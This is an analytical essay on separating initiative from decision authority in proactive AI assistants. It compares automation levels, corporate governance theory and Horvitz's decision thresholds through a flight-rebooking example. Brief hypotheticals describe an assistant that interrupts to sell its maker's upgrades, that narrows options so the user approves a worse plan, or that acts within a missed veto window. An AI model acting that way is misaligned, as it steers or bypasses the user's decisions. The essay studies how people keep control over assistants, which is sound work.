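# Separating Initiative from Decision Authority in Proactive AI Assistants

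## What initiative and decision authority mean in an assistant

A proactive assistant is an AI system that can raise a matter, or begin work on it, without a specific request. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which waits for a question, it watches a calendar, an inbox or a screen and alerts the user when it finds something. Suppose an assistant has access to its user's calendar and travel bookings. On Monday it finds that a colleague has just added a client meeting at 2:30 p.m. on Thursday, when the user's flight home leaves at 3:10. It messages the user about the clash, proposes a seat on the 6:45 flight for a $90 change fee, and leaves the booking unchanged until the user answers.

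Initiative is the power to start an interaction by raising a matter, interrupting, asking a question or making a proposal. The assistant used it when it sent the message. Decision authority is the right to approve, refuse or change a proposed action. The user holds this right, and can answer "yes", "no" or "find me something at five".

An assistant can have either power without the other, which gives four arrangements:

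| | The user settles the booking | The assistant settles the booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user starts | The user spots the clash, asks for later flights and picks one | The user spots the clash and says "book anything after five for under $150"; the assistant picks and pays |
| The assistant starts | The assistant reports the clash, proposes a flight and waits | The assistant finds the clash, rebooks and reports afterwards |

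Real software fills all four cells. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), the printed record of a debate between two interface researchers, describes examples for three of them. FilmFinder, from Ben Shneiderman's laboratory at the University of Maryland, has neither initiative nor decision authority. It plots some 1,500 films as coloured dots by year and popularity, and the user narrows them down with sliders. Letizia, from Pattie Maes's group at MIT, has only initiative. It follows the user's web browsing, looks ahead through the links on the current page, and points out pages that match the user's interests. Kasbah, from the same group, has delegated authority but no initiative. A user who wants to sell a CD tells the Kasbah agent to ask $12, go no lower than $9, take up to two months, and keep the price high until near the end. The agent then haggles with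 other people or their agents.

Agents with both powers appear only in later work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role they leave to the user. At the top level, the user is an observer who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. Its examples of this level are Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. An off switch gives much coarser control than decision authority. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) separates the power to shut an agent down from the mandate, the revocable authorization under which it acts for someone, and points out that a vendor may hold the shutdown power while a customer holds the mandate.

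Designers often put initiative and decision authority on a single scale. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) cites a continuum by Isbell and Pierce that runs from the user doing everything to the system acting on the user's behalf, and scales of automation have a similar shape. Letizia and Kasbah are hard to rank on a single scale because Kasbah does more on its own, while Letizia starts more on its own. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) separates the two qualities. Its five dimensions of proactive assistance include what triggers the work and how far the agent then proceeds.

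### Speaking first is not yet initiative

A timer that the user set for two o'clock speaks first, but it decides nothing, because the user fixed both the moment and the message in advance. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, draw the line by asking what the system still had to choose. On their definition an intervention is proactive only if it meets four conditions:

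- The system introduces something the instruction did not already entail, such as an opportunity, a moment, a subgoal or a question.
- It could have stayed silent or done something else.
- It chose on the basis of beliefs about the user's aims, the environment and the consequences.
- Its objective includes a benefit that the user would endorse or that serves the shared task.

The timer fails the first condition. An assistant that receives the vague request "sort out Thursday" and weighs whether to ask a question or go ahead can meet all four, even though the user spoke first.

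The fourth condition should not be part of the definition of initiative, because initiative is a power that an assistant can use badly. An assistant that interrupts only to sell its maker's seat upgrades has still taken initiative, whoever benefits.

Initiative also has a weaker and a stronger form. Chu-Carroll and Brown's *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* describes a student who wants to take a course on natural language processing to meet a seminar requirement and asks an adviser who teaches it. The adviser can simply give the name. If the adviser instead objects that the student lacks a prerequisite, the adviser takes over the lead in the conversation ("dialogue initiative"). If the adviser then proposes a different course, the adviser also takes over the lead in the plan ("task initiative"). In the flight case, "your flight clashes with a meeting" is the weaker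 form, and adding the 6:45 is the stronger.

The two forms of initiative are often held by different speakers. Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns of dialogue in which one speaker, playing the system, helped a manager plan rail freight. The system led the conversation while the manager led the planning in 26.3% of turns, and the system led both in only 3.5%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the three people who labelled a sample agreed only weakly on task initiative (a kappa of 0.57, where 0.67 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions). Even task initiative, the stronger form, falls short of decision authority, since the adviser who proposes another course still cannot make the student take it.

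### The claim, and two meanings of "safe"

One proposal for proactive assistants gives them initiative but not decision authority, on the theory that this makes them both useful and safe. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) implements this almost exactly in software. Its assistant starts in an observing mode, where it can only use read-only tools, wait, or message the user with a proposal. If the user accepts, a second component carries out the goal, and if the user declines, the assistant goes back to observing. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* asks for something similar in advice. It wants AI to raise ethical considerations that a person has missed, without pressure, and leave the person to weigh them. It also raises the concern that such an AI could become annoying or push an agenda.

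Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They argue that large corporations, among other organizations, survive partly because the people who initiate and implement decisions are not the ones who ratify and monitor them. Managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their choices, so somebody else has to check them. The same reasoning seems to apply to an assistant, which bears none of the consequences of booking a bad flight. Fama and Jensen expect scattered shareholders, most of whom are "not qualified for roles in the decision process", to delegate the checking to people with the relevant knowledge. The user of an assistant usually has no board to delegate to, so they have to ratify its proposals themselves.

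The useful half of the claim is easy to grant in the flight case, since the user had not seen the clash. The safe half depends on which of two things "safe" means. It could mean that the assistant takes no action the user has not approved. Or it could mean that the user never ends up with an outcome they would have rejected on reflection, with the relevant facts in view and some time to weigh them. (If the 6:45 then sits on the runway for two hours, that is bad luck and no failure in this second sense.)

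A user can approve an action that they would have rejected had they known more. Suppose the user's meeting clashes with their flight, and the assistant proposes only a later flight, even though it can see from a colleague's emails that the colleague would happily move the meeting to the morning. The user taps "yes" between two calls, pays $90 and gets home at midnight. They approved every action, but would have declined the whole plan had they known about the alternative. An unapproved action can also have a welcome result, as when the assistant rebooks without asking and the user is delighted. An assistant can also do harm without taking any unapproved action, for example if it finds the clash but never mentions it and the user misses the plane.

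Tang and colleagues build this distinction into their mathematics. A ledger records which objects, purposes and actions the user has authorized and when the authorization expires. Only a verified event, such as consent or revocation, can change the ledger, so accepting a suggestion does not widen the assistant's permission. They treat the outcomes a user would endorse in the long run as hidden quantities that the system can only estimate. Much of the first meaning's appeal is probably that an engineer can check a log for unapproved actions, while nobody can look up what a user would have thought on reflection.

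The second meaning covers harms that can occur without any unapproved action. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position* that proactive agents shape what people ask and decide, and that without limits on timing and scope they risk "premature steering", or pushing a person towards an answer before the question is clear. They did not test this experimentally. In a small study by Abbas and colleagues, twelve graduate students spent two weeks with PITCH, a coaching agent that opened a conversation every morning and evening but had no decision authority. Across 336 conversations, the participants took up some suggestions, negotiated others and at times resisted, so the agent's initiative hardly overpowered them. But the agent also behaved rigidly and took turns too early in some of these conversations. Withholding authority did not prevent these problems, and there is little reason to expect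 that it would.

### Maes, Shneiderman and mixed initiative

The idea of separating initiative from decision authority grew out of an argument in the 1990s over whether software should have either. Shneiderman and Maes debated it at two conferences in 1997. Shneiderman favoured "direct manipulation", his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in small reversible steps and see the result at once. He argued that users who can see and predict what the system does will take responsibility for the outcome. He also thought that people notice things no programmer would think to look for. When his group plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders, some odd lines of dots looked like a bug but turned out to be drug arrests, all from one county on one day.

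Maes replied that this works for trained professionals with tidy data, but that most people would soon be untrained users of the web, which was messy and kept changing. Overloaded people delegate, and she said they need "extra eyes or extra ears" to look out for things and "extra hands or extra brains" to act for them.

Those two phrases describe initiative and delegated authority quite precisely, but the debate mostly used "agent" for both. Shneiderman's worry about responsibility applies mainly to delegated authority. His example of the drug arrests concerns initiative, because a user who sees only what an agent brings up may never see the odd pattern. Maes's main defence was that she worked on problems where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page. That defence is fair for Letizia but much weaker for an assistant that can buy plane tickets. By the end, Maes and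 Shneiderman had moved closer. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and wanted users to be able to bypass them, and Shneiderman accepted adaptive machinery as long as it stayed beneath a predictable interface.

Mixed-initiative interaction was an attempt to combine the two positions. Marti Hearst's introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, described it as a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) illustrated this with LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook. When the user opens an email, LookOut reads it, estimates the chance that the user wants to schedule something, and uses that estimate to decide whether to stay quiet, ask, or go ahead. If it goes ahead, it opens the calendar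 and fills in an appointment, which the user can edit and then save. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a "courteous butler" who makes occasional suggestions and withdraws if the user is busy.

The user still has the final say over the appointment, but LookOut opens a window without being asked. So even the first meaning of "safe" needs a threshold for what counts as an action. Most people would count paying a change fee as an action, but not opening a calendar.

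Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the phrase "mixed initiative" to a 1970 teaching program by Carbonell and find no consensus on its definition since. Their own definition, written for teams of people and robots, counts initiative as mixed only when each side is authorized to take control from the other. The flight assistant would barely qualify, since it can never take the booking decision away from the user. Using one term for both starting and deciding may suit a rescue robot whose operator has gone days without sleep, but it obscures an arrangement in which the assistant can start a task and the user keeps the decision.

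### The steps a proposal passes through

The user's decision authority applies directly at only one of the six steps between the calendar clash and a new ticket.

1. Noticing. The assistant has to look at both the calendar and the bookings, and treat the overlap as a problem.
2. Speaking. It has to settle whether to raise the matter now, later or never. Ferreira calls this the activation problem and gives the case of an agent that picks up a critical warning from work, a burst of messages about a school event and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. Nothing in the signals themselves fixes which should come first.
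3. Selecting. The airline may have five later flights, and the meeting might move. The user's message contains one flight.
4. Wording. "Keep your meeting for $90" and "get home at midnight for $90" describe the same ticket.
5. Approving. The user accepts, refuses or asks for something else.
6. Carrying out. Software makes the purchase, and the user's "yes" may leave a good deal open. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* the component that takes over after approval works alone and messages the user only when it has finished or found the task impossible. For the flight, that could leave the seat, the fare class and the fate of the old ticket to the software.

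## Dividing a decision into steps and assigning each one

Engineers were dividing decisions between people and machines long before anyone had an AI assistant. The best-known scheme goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page report on controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. The operator of such a vehicle uses its sensors and mechanical arms to search for objects and recover them, and a computer can take over more or less of that work. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation to describe how much. Later writers mostly use the version that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, which in paraphrase runs:

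| Level | What the computer does | If the person does not respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists every available action | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out that action if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
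| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer has already acted |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer has already acted |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer has already acted |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The computer has already acted |

The published list has no column for silence, but the entries follow from its wording.

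*Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, gives almost the same list and adds the rule that for tasks with more uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4. An assistant that changes a plane ticket when its user taps "yes" is at level 5, so it would break this rule if a $90 change counts as risky. The user decides at both levels, but at level 4 they also have to make the change themselves on the airline's website, where they would probably see the other flights.

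### What a level leaves open

The person has the final say at levels 2 to 5 because nothing happens until they choose, but the computer's share of the decision grows considerably across those levels. Suppose the user could take one of five later flights on Thursday or move the meeting. At level 2 they see all six options. At level 3 they might see three, and at levels 4 and 5 they see only the 6:45 flight. They can still reject it, but the assistant has mostly made the choice by then, and whoever narrows the options can influence which one is chosen.

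Even level 2 gives the user less choice than it seems to, because a list of alternatives is complete only for a given definition of the problem. An assistant that treats the clash as a travel problem could list all five flights and meet the description of level 2 without ever mentioning that the meeting might be moved.

A level also doesn't show who raised the matter. Level 5 covers both an assistant that finds the clash on its own, proposes the 6:45 and waits for approval, and one that does nothing until the user writes "my meeting overlaps my flight, find me a later one". This omission probably did little harm in undersea work, where the operator was already working at the controls, but it matters much more for software that can interrupt someone at dinner.

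The FAA chapter discusses initiative separately from its ten-level scale. It defines decision aids as systems that support a person's decisions "either unsolicited or by user request", but the levels don't reflect this distinction. In its discussion of adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change, the chapter notes that users prefer to be in control, but that the system may sometimes have to start the help itself, particularly when the workload changes fast. It could do so, for example, when the user has begun to ignore a critical amount of information. A designer could use this trigger at level 3 or level 7.

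### From approval to a veto window

At level 5 the computer acts only if the user approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the user stops it within a limited time, the veto window. Human-factors engineers call these arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception", respectively.

In the flight case, a level 6 assistant might write at eleven o'clock, "At noon I'll move you to the 6:45 flight unless you tell me not to." If the user is in a meeting until half past twelve, their chance to refuse expires while they are busy, and they pay $90 without deciding to. So the first meaning of "safe", that the assistant takes no action the user has not approved, can hold at every level up to 5 but fails at level 6.

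There are good reasons to want a veto window anyway. Suppose an assistant makes 100 proposals, of which the user would want 90, and the user misses 20 of the messages. Suppose also that the missed messages are a fair sample, and that the user judges correctly whatever they do read. The missed messages then contain 18 good proposals and 2 bad ones. An assistant that needs approval carries out none of these 20, and an assistant with a veto window carries out all of them. If a good change is worth *g* to the user and a bad one costs *b*, the veto window does better when

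18*g* > 2*b*, or *b* < 9*g*.

The number of missed messages cancels out of this comparison. It affects how much is at stake, while the choice between the two arrangements depends on how often the assistant is right and how bad its mistakes are. A wrongly archived newsletter costs almost nothing, so a veto window suits it well. A bad change to a non-refundable ticket could easily cost more than nine times what a good one is worth. (The assumption that people judge correctly whatever they read is generous to both arrangements.)

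The length of the window also matters, but the ten levels don't account for it. Ten seconds and two days are both level 6. If the window is two days, the user will almost certainly see the message, though the last seat on the 6:45 may sell in the meantime. Users will usually miss a message that gives them only ten seconds, in which case the assistant is effectively operating at level 7.

### Four stages of a task

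A single level of automation describes a whole job poorly, because a machine can do nearly all of the watching and none of the acting. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

Rating each stage separately helps describe assistants that only give warnings. To warn a user that a flight clashes with a meeting, an assistant must read the calendar and the bookings, compare them and recognise a problem that the user missed. On the original scale it looks like level 1, because it offers the user no actions to choose from. With separate stages, it scores high on acquiring and analysing information and stays at level 1 on selecting an action.

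The two early stages involve judgement, even though nothing in the world changes during them. They roughly match what the FAA chapter calls information automation, which includes filtering data, transforming it and estimating how confident to be in it. An assistant that filters out a colleague's email about moving the meeting has removed an option before it starts to select one. The chapter recommends that a system indicate when its data are incomplete or uncertain. The flight assistant might add, "I can see your work calendar but not your family's".

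The four stages don't include deciding whether to interrupt the user, which the assistant must still do after the analysis. Two assistants could have the same level at all four stages, yet one could send a message at once while the other waits until the user next opens the travel page. The stages also end with the action, so they don't cover checking afterwards whether it was a good one.

### The same split inside a corporation

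The last of Fama and Jensen's four steps is monitoring, which means measuring how well the people making decisions have performed and rewarding them accordingly. They call initiation and implementation together "decision management", and ratification (the choice of which proposals to implement) and monitoring together "decision control". Large corporations assign these two functions to different people.

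Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, credit Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means with first documenting, in 1932, that ownership and control had become separate in large corporations. Managers who do not own the company may make deals that benefit themselves, slack off, spend its money on comforts, or expand it for its own sake. Berle and Means looked mainly to the law for a remedy, while Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) put more weight on private arrangements such as financial incentives.

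Fama and Jensen argue that the split protects shareholders, who bear most of the loss from a bad decision. Shareholders are "residual claimants", meaning that they receive whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. Imagine a manager who wants a lavish new headquarters. If the same manager can propose it and approve it, the manager gets the building and the shareholders pay. If a board has to approve it, the manager must persuade people who have much less to gain from it. If the board also reviews the results, and can dismiss the manager and set the manager's pay, then a manager who pushes through a bad project risks losing the job or earning less. Fama and Jensen still allow the same person to propose some decisions and ratify others, as long as no one has exclusive rights over both steps for the same decision.

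Owners usually lack the knowledge to avoid this problem by proposing everything themselves. Fama and Jensen use "specific information" for details that are hard to pass from one person to another. In a complex organization, many people hold pieces of this information, and it is easier to let them make proposals than to send everything they know upwards. Similarly, in the flight case, the assistant knows the departure times, the fares and what is in the colleague's emails, while the user knows what an evening at home is worth to them. This is a decent argument for letting the assistant start and the user decide.

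When one or a few people hold all the relevant knowledge, as in many small firms, Fama and Jensen expect the same people to propose and approve decisions. The safeguard is that these people also own the firm, so they pay for their own mistakes. This safeguard is hard to apply to an assistant because there is no obvious way to make it pay the $90, although its maker could promise to refund bad bookings.

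An assistant's user most closely resembles the owners in a case that Fama and Jensen call unusual, where one or a few outsiders hold all the residual claims. Control can then in principle be "direct and simple", with the owners themselves ratifying and monitoring the important decisions and setting rewards. Fama and Jensen add that in complex organizations the knowledge needed to check decisions is also scattered, so even a sole owner would want to delegate some of the checking.

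The comparison is weakest on where the decision-maker gets information. A board has sources other than the chief executive. Fama and Jensen expect it to hear from several top managers about one another's proposals and from lower-level managers about the top managers, and to protect top managers from reprisals by other top managers. Shareholders can also watch the share price, and a badly run company may attract a takeover. The user of an assistant often has only one source, the assistant that made the proposal.

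In a footnote, Fama and Jensen mention the accountants' rule of thumb that whoever sends out the bills should not also receive or record the payments. An assistant combines similar jobs when it books a flight, sorts the inbox where the airline's confirmation arrives, and then reports that everything went well. The user can revoke the assistant's access without organizing anybody else, just as Fama and Jensen describe each investor in a mutual fund withdrawing money on demand. This is a strong power, but the user has to notice that something is wrong before using it.

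The analogy relies on Fama and Jensen's argument from survival. Organizations that deliver what customers want at the lowest price tend to last, so a feature common to the survivors is presumably useful. Fama and Jensen find this split in corporations, large partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits, but they do not measure what owners lose without it. These organizations have boards, rival informants and the threat of dismissal in addition to a right of approval, so their survival provides little evidence of how well approval would work by itself.

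### Five roles for the user

More recent schemes describe AI agents directly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names each of its five levels after the user's role and illustrates them all with the same request, for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent has the same model and tools at every level.

1. **Operator.** The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, and summarizes reports on request.
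2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's work at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can comment, pause it or request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent comes to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or needs a sign-off on a consequential action.
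5. **Observer.** The agent does everything, and the user can read the log or shut it down.

The paper treats these levels as the developer's choice. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a simple one run alone for days on a narrow task.

The step from consultant to approver resembles a change between levels 2 and 5 of the older scale. Before writing up the research, the level 3 agent may ask the user what they want from the report. The level 4 agent picks a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks the user to confirm it, offering other formats only if the user says no. In both cases, the user has the final say over the format. The paper lists "meaningless rubber stamping", or approving something without really examining it, as an open problem for the level 4 agent.

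Unprompted proposals fit this scheme poorly because it defines the user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services, whether a person or another AI system. In the paper's example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent. The chatbot is then the medical agent's user. It remains the user even if the medical agent asks it questions in return, because the chatbot made the original request.

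In the flight case, nobody made a request about the flight, so on a strict reading there is no user whose role the scheme could rank. On a looser reading, the user made the request when they installed the assistant and, in effect, told it to look after their travel, but then every matter the assistant raises afterwards counts as a response to that request. The definition would no longer distinguish an assistant that raises matters unprompted from one that waits to be asked.

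The paper's proposed test has the same gap. Evaluators would give an agent a benchmark task, first with no help and then with increasing user involvement, until its success rate passed a chosen threshold. The least involvement needed to pass that threshold would determine the agent's level. This could show how much help an agent needs to finish a task, but not whether it would have noticed the task without being asked, because the evaluators assign the task at the start.

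The lowest level still leaves room for initiative. An agent working for an operator may watch what the user is doing and propose actions, but it may not carry them out until the user approves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes this level as well suited to high-stakes work that takes expertise. An assistant could therefore raise matters all day and still have the lowest level of autonomy, which makes sense if autonomy means acting without the user but is confusing if it means starting things.

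Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, try to fix this by making the starting of tasks a form of authority in its own right. Their scheme has four such forms: carrying out a task, breaking it into parts, starting a new one without an external trigger, and rearranging who works with whom. They also make autonomy depend on the situation, which they write as

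AutonomyLevel = *f*(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern).

Under a rule like this, the same assistant could accept a free seat change alone and have to ask about one that costs $90.

After separating the four powers, the paper arranges them in five cumulative levels. An agent can have or lack each power, which gives sixteen possible combinations, but the levels use only four. A "SuggestiveAssistant" may offer suggestions but has none of the powers, like the passive tool one level below. A "DelegatedExecutor" may carry out tasks, a "ProactiveActor" may also break them up and start sub-tasks, and an "AutonomousOrchestrator" has all four powers. No level has the combination that a safe proactive assistant is supposed to have, which is the power to start tasks without the power to carry them out.

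Hasan and colleagues' comparison with the older scale is also awkward. They match the ProactiveActor to level 6, where the computer acts unless someone vetoes it, and level 7, where it acts and then reports. Yet they also require human approval for its critical decisions, which is level 5. They offer the matching only as a rough guide. The paper sets out a vision, illustrated with one requirements-analysis tool, and doesn't test whether the levels help anyone.

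### The dispute over levels

In 2017 several researchers responded to a paper by David Kaber, a human-factors engineer, by questioning whether levels of automation were worth keeping. Kaber had found the evidence for them inconsistent but still thought them useful. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich objected that a level describes who does what at a single moment and leaves out how the person and the machine depend on each other throughout the work.

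In the flight case, the assistant can find the clash only if the user keeps the calendar up to date. The user can judge the 6:45 only if the assistant mentions that the meeting might move. If the 6:45 sells out before the user approves it, the assistant needs to know whether the user would take the 7:50 or prefer to leave the meeting early. "Level 5" correctly describes the moment of approval, but a designer couldn't learn these requirements from the label alone.

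In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning make a different criticism of the scheme. They argue that levels predict very little about how people perform in complex work. The main evidence that levels do predict performance comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, only four of which used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning examined those four along with an experiment of their own, which used licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. Across these five experiments, most of the correlations between the degree of automation and operators' performance, workload or situation awareness were zero. In their own experiment, the degree of automation showed no relation to performance or workload but had a rank correlation of 1 with situation awareness.

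They also reported that several airlines began by training pilots with a strict hierarchy of automation and then dropped it, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that do not fit a hierarchy. In another of their examples, a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone in the room found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. This is an anecdote, but it comes from people who had spent five or six meetings on the question.

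Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the scheme he had helped to write. He based his defence on a trade-off model that combines stages and levels into a single "degree of automation", which rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. As the degree rises, people perform better with less effort while the automation works, but perform worse when it fails. Wickens argued that simplifying parts of this model and elaborating others would address some of Kaber's concerns about using it in design.

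Jamieson and Skraaning published a fuller critique in 2019. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the critics had not properly tested the trade-off (the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder). This objection partly applies to the earlier critique too. Of the five studies that Jamieson and Skraaning tabulated, only one, with air traffic controllers, has any figures for what happened when people had to take over by hand. Those figures are all zero, which favours the critics, but one study is weak evidence. It remains unclear whether more automation makes failures worse when skilled people do complex work.

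None of this settles the objection from Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, since even a model that predicted performance well could leave out how two parties depend on each other. It does suggest a modest use for levels as a quick way to say whether an action needs the user's approval or goes ahead unless the user objects, but they are a poor basis for predicting how well a particular user will do with a particular assistant.

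### The flight on each scheme

The flight assistant reports the clash, proposes the 6:45, waits for an answer and then makes the change. Only some of the schemes have a category that clearly fits this assistant.

| Scheme | Where the assistant falls | What fits badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten levels | Level 5, since it proposes one flight and changes the ticket after a yes | The level would be the same if the user had asked for a later flight |
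| Four stages | High on acquiring and analysing information, level 4 on selecting a flight, level 5 on carrying out the change | No stage covers the choice to send a message |
| Fama and Jensen | The assistant initiates and implements; the user ratifies and monitors | The user relies on the assistant for most of the facts |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Level 1 or level 4 | Nobody made an initial request about the flight |
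| Hasan and colleagues | It can start a task but cannot carry it out unapproved | No level has this combination |

The two candidates in the fourth row are at nearly opposite ends of that scale. The assistant resembles level 1 in that it does nothing until the user approves. But a level 1 user is an operator who runs the whole workflow, and this user did not know there was a problem. In that respect, they are closer to the level 4 approver, who signs off on a finished choice.

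If the assistant instead writes that it will switch the flight at noon unless the user objects, it moves from level 5 to level 6 on the older scale. If the user misses the message, only the assistant has ratified the decision, in Fama and Jensen's terms. None of the five user roles describes this user. An approver has to say yes before a consequential action, and an observer can stop an agent only by shutting it down. This user can stop one purchase by objecting and leave the assistant running.

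## How an assistant chooses between silence, a question and action

Before the user could decide anything about the flight, the assistant had to choose to send its message, and most schemes for dividing up a task leave out that choice. Because an assistant can't see what its user wants, Horvitz proposed in 1999 that it estimate the chance that the user wants help, work out what each response would be worth on average, and pick the best one. Much of the current work on proactive assistants still builds on this rule, although newer systems often estimate that chance without explicitly comparing the downsides of each response.

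### Horvitz's rule

Let G stand for a goal that the user may or may not have. For LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling add-on, G is wanting to see the calendar or make an appointment. The evidence, such as the words of an email, gives a probability *p* that the user has this goal. If the assistant can only act (A) or do nothing (¬A), there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good that outcome is for the user:

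- u(A,G): the assistant acts, and the user wanted it to.
- u(A,¬G): the assistant acts, and the user didn't want it to.
- u(¬A,G): the assistant does nothing, and the user wanted help.
- u(¬A,¬G): the assistant does nothing, and the user wanted nothing.

On average, acting is worth

*p*·u(A,G) + (1 − *p*)·u(A,¬G),

and doing nothing is worth

*p*·u(¬A,G) + (1 − *p*)·u(¬A,¬G).

Both are straight lines when plotted against *p*. Doing nothing is normally better at *p* = 0 and acting is normally better at *p* = 1, so the lines cross somewhere in between. To find the crossing point, write *h* for the harm of an unwanted action, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), and *b* for the benefit of a wanted one, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). The two lines are equal when *p*·*b* = (1 − *p*)·*h*, which gives

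*p** = *h* / (*h* + *b*).

The assistant should act when *p* is above the threshold *p**. The threshold is 0.5 if the harm and the benefit are equal, and 0.9 if the harm is nine times the benefit. The same nine-to-one trade-off separated approval from a veto window for an assistant that was right nine times in ten.

Horvitz then adds the option of asking the user (D, for dialogue), which is worth

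*p*·u(D,G) + (1 − *p*)·u(D,¬G).

A needless question usually bothers people less than a needless action, so at *p* = 0 the dialogue line is above the action line. When the user does want the service, asking first is usually a little worse than just providing it, so at *p* = 1 the dialogue line is below. This often makes asking the best choice in the middle. The same algebra gives a threshold between silence and asking,

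*p*₁ = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)]),

and another between asking and acting,

*p*₂ = [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)]).

As long as *p*₁ is below *p*₂, the assistant only has to compare *p* with these two numbers.

### How LookOut used it

LookOut gets its *p* from a text classifier that Horvitz first trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. If *p* falls between the two thresholds, LookOut asks. In one mode, an animated character appears, asks aloud whether the user wants an appointment, and listens for replies such as "sure" or "do it". If the user says "go away", the character nods and disappears. If the user says nothing, it waits for a time that depends on *p*, makes an apologetic gesture and leaves. LookOut therefore treats silence as a no, unlike an assistant with a veto window, which goes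 ahead unless the user objects.

A good offer can still come too early. Horvitz timed how long several users looked at a message before opening the calendar by hand, and found that they spent more time on longer messages, up to a plateau. LookOut delays its offers to match these times. Users can also let it learn their own timing or set a fixed delay.

Horvitz presents LookOut as an illustration of twelve design principles. Four of them make up the decision rule: allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, consider what the user is busy with, weigh costs against benefits, and ask when a question would settle an important doubt. Several others limit the damage from a wrong guess. Users should be able to start or stop the service easily, dismiss an offer and correct an imperfect result, and the system should do less when it is less certain. For example, when LookOut can't find a date and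 time in an email, it opens the calendar at the most relevant week and leaves the exact time to the user. The remaining principles are that the system should improve on doing the job by hand, behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning.

None of the twelve reserves a decision for the user. Under Horvitz's rule, the assistant asks before acting only when asking has the higher expected utility.

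### The thresholds in the flight case

The flight example can illustrate the rule with invented numbers. Let G mean that the user wants to move to the 6:45. Suppose changing the flight is worth 1 if the user wants to move and 0 if they don't. Leaving them alone is worth 1 if they don't want to move and 0.3 if they do, since they may still notice the clash themselves. Asking is worth 0.8 either way, assuming the user answers correctly, the assistant follows the answer, and the interruption reduces the value by 0.2.

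| Chance that the user wants the change | Silence | Question | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | **0.93** | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | **0.80** | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.335 | 0.80 | **0.95** |

The threshold for asking is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.286, and the threshold for acting is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8. The assistant stays silent below 0.286, asks from there up to 0.8, and acts above 0.8.

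Without decision authority, the assistant can't act without asking, so it asks at every *p* above 0.286. At *p* = 0.95, it asks a question worth 0.8 when it could have taken an action worth 0.95, so the user loses 0.15 in expected utility. When *p* is below 0.8, the user loses nothing, because the assistant would have asked or stayed silent anyway. The user therefore loses utility only in the cases where the assistant is most confident about what the user wants.

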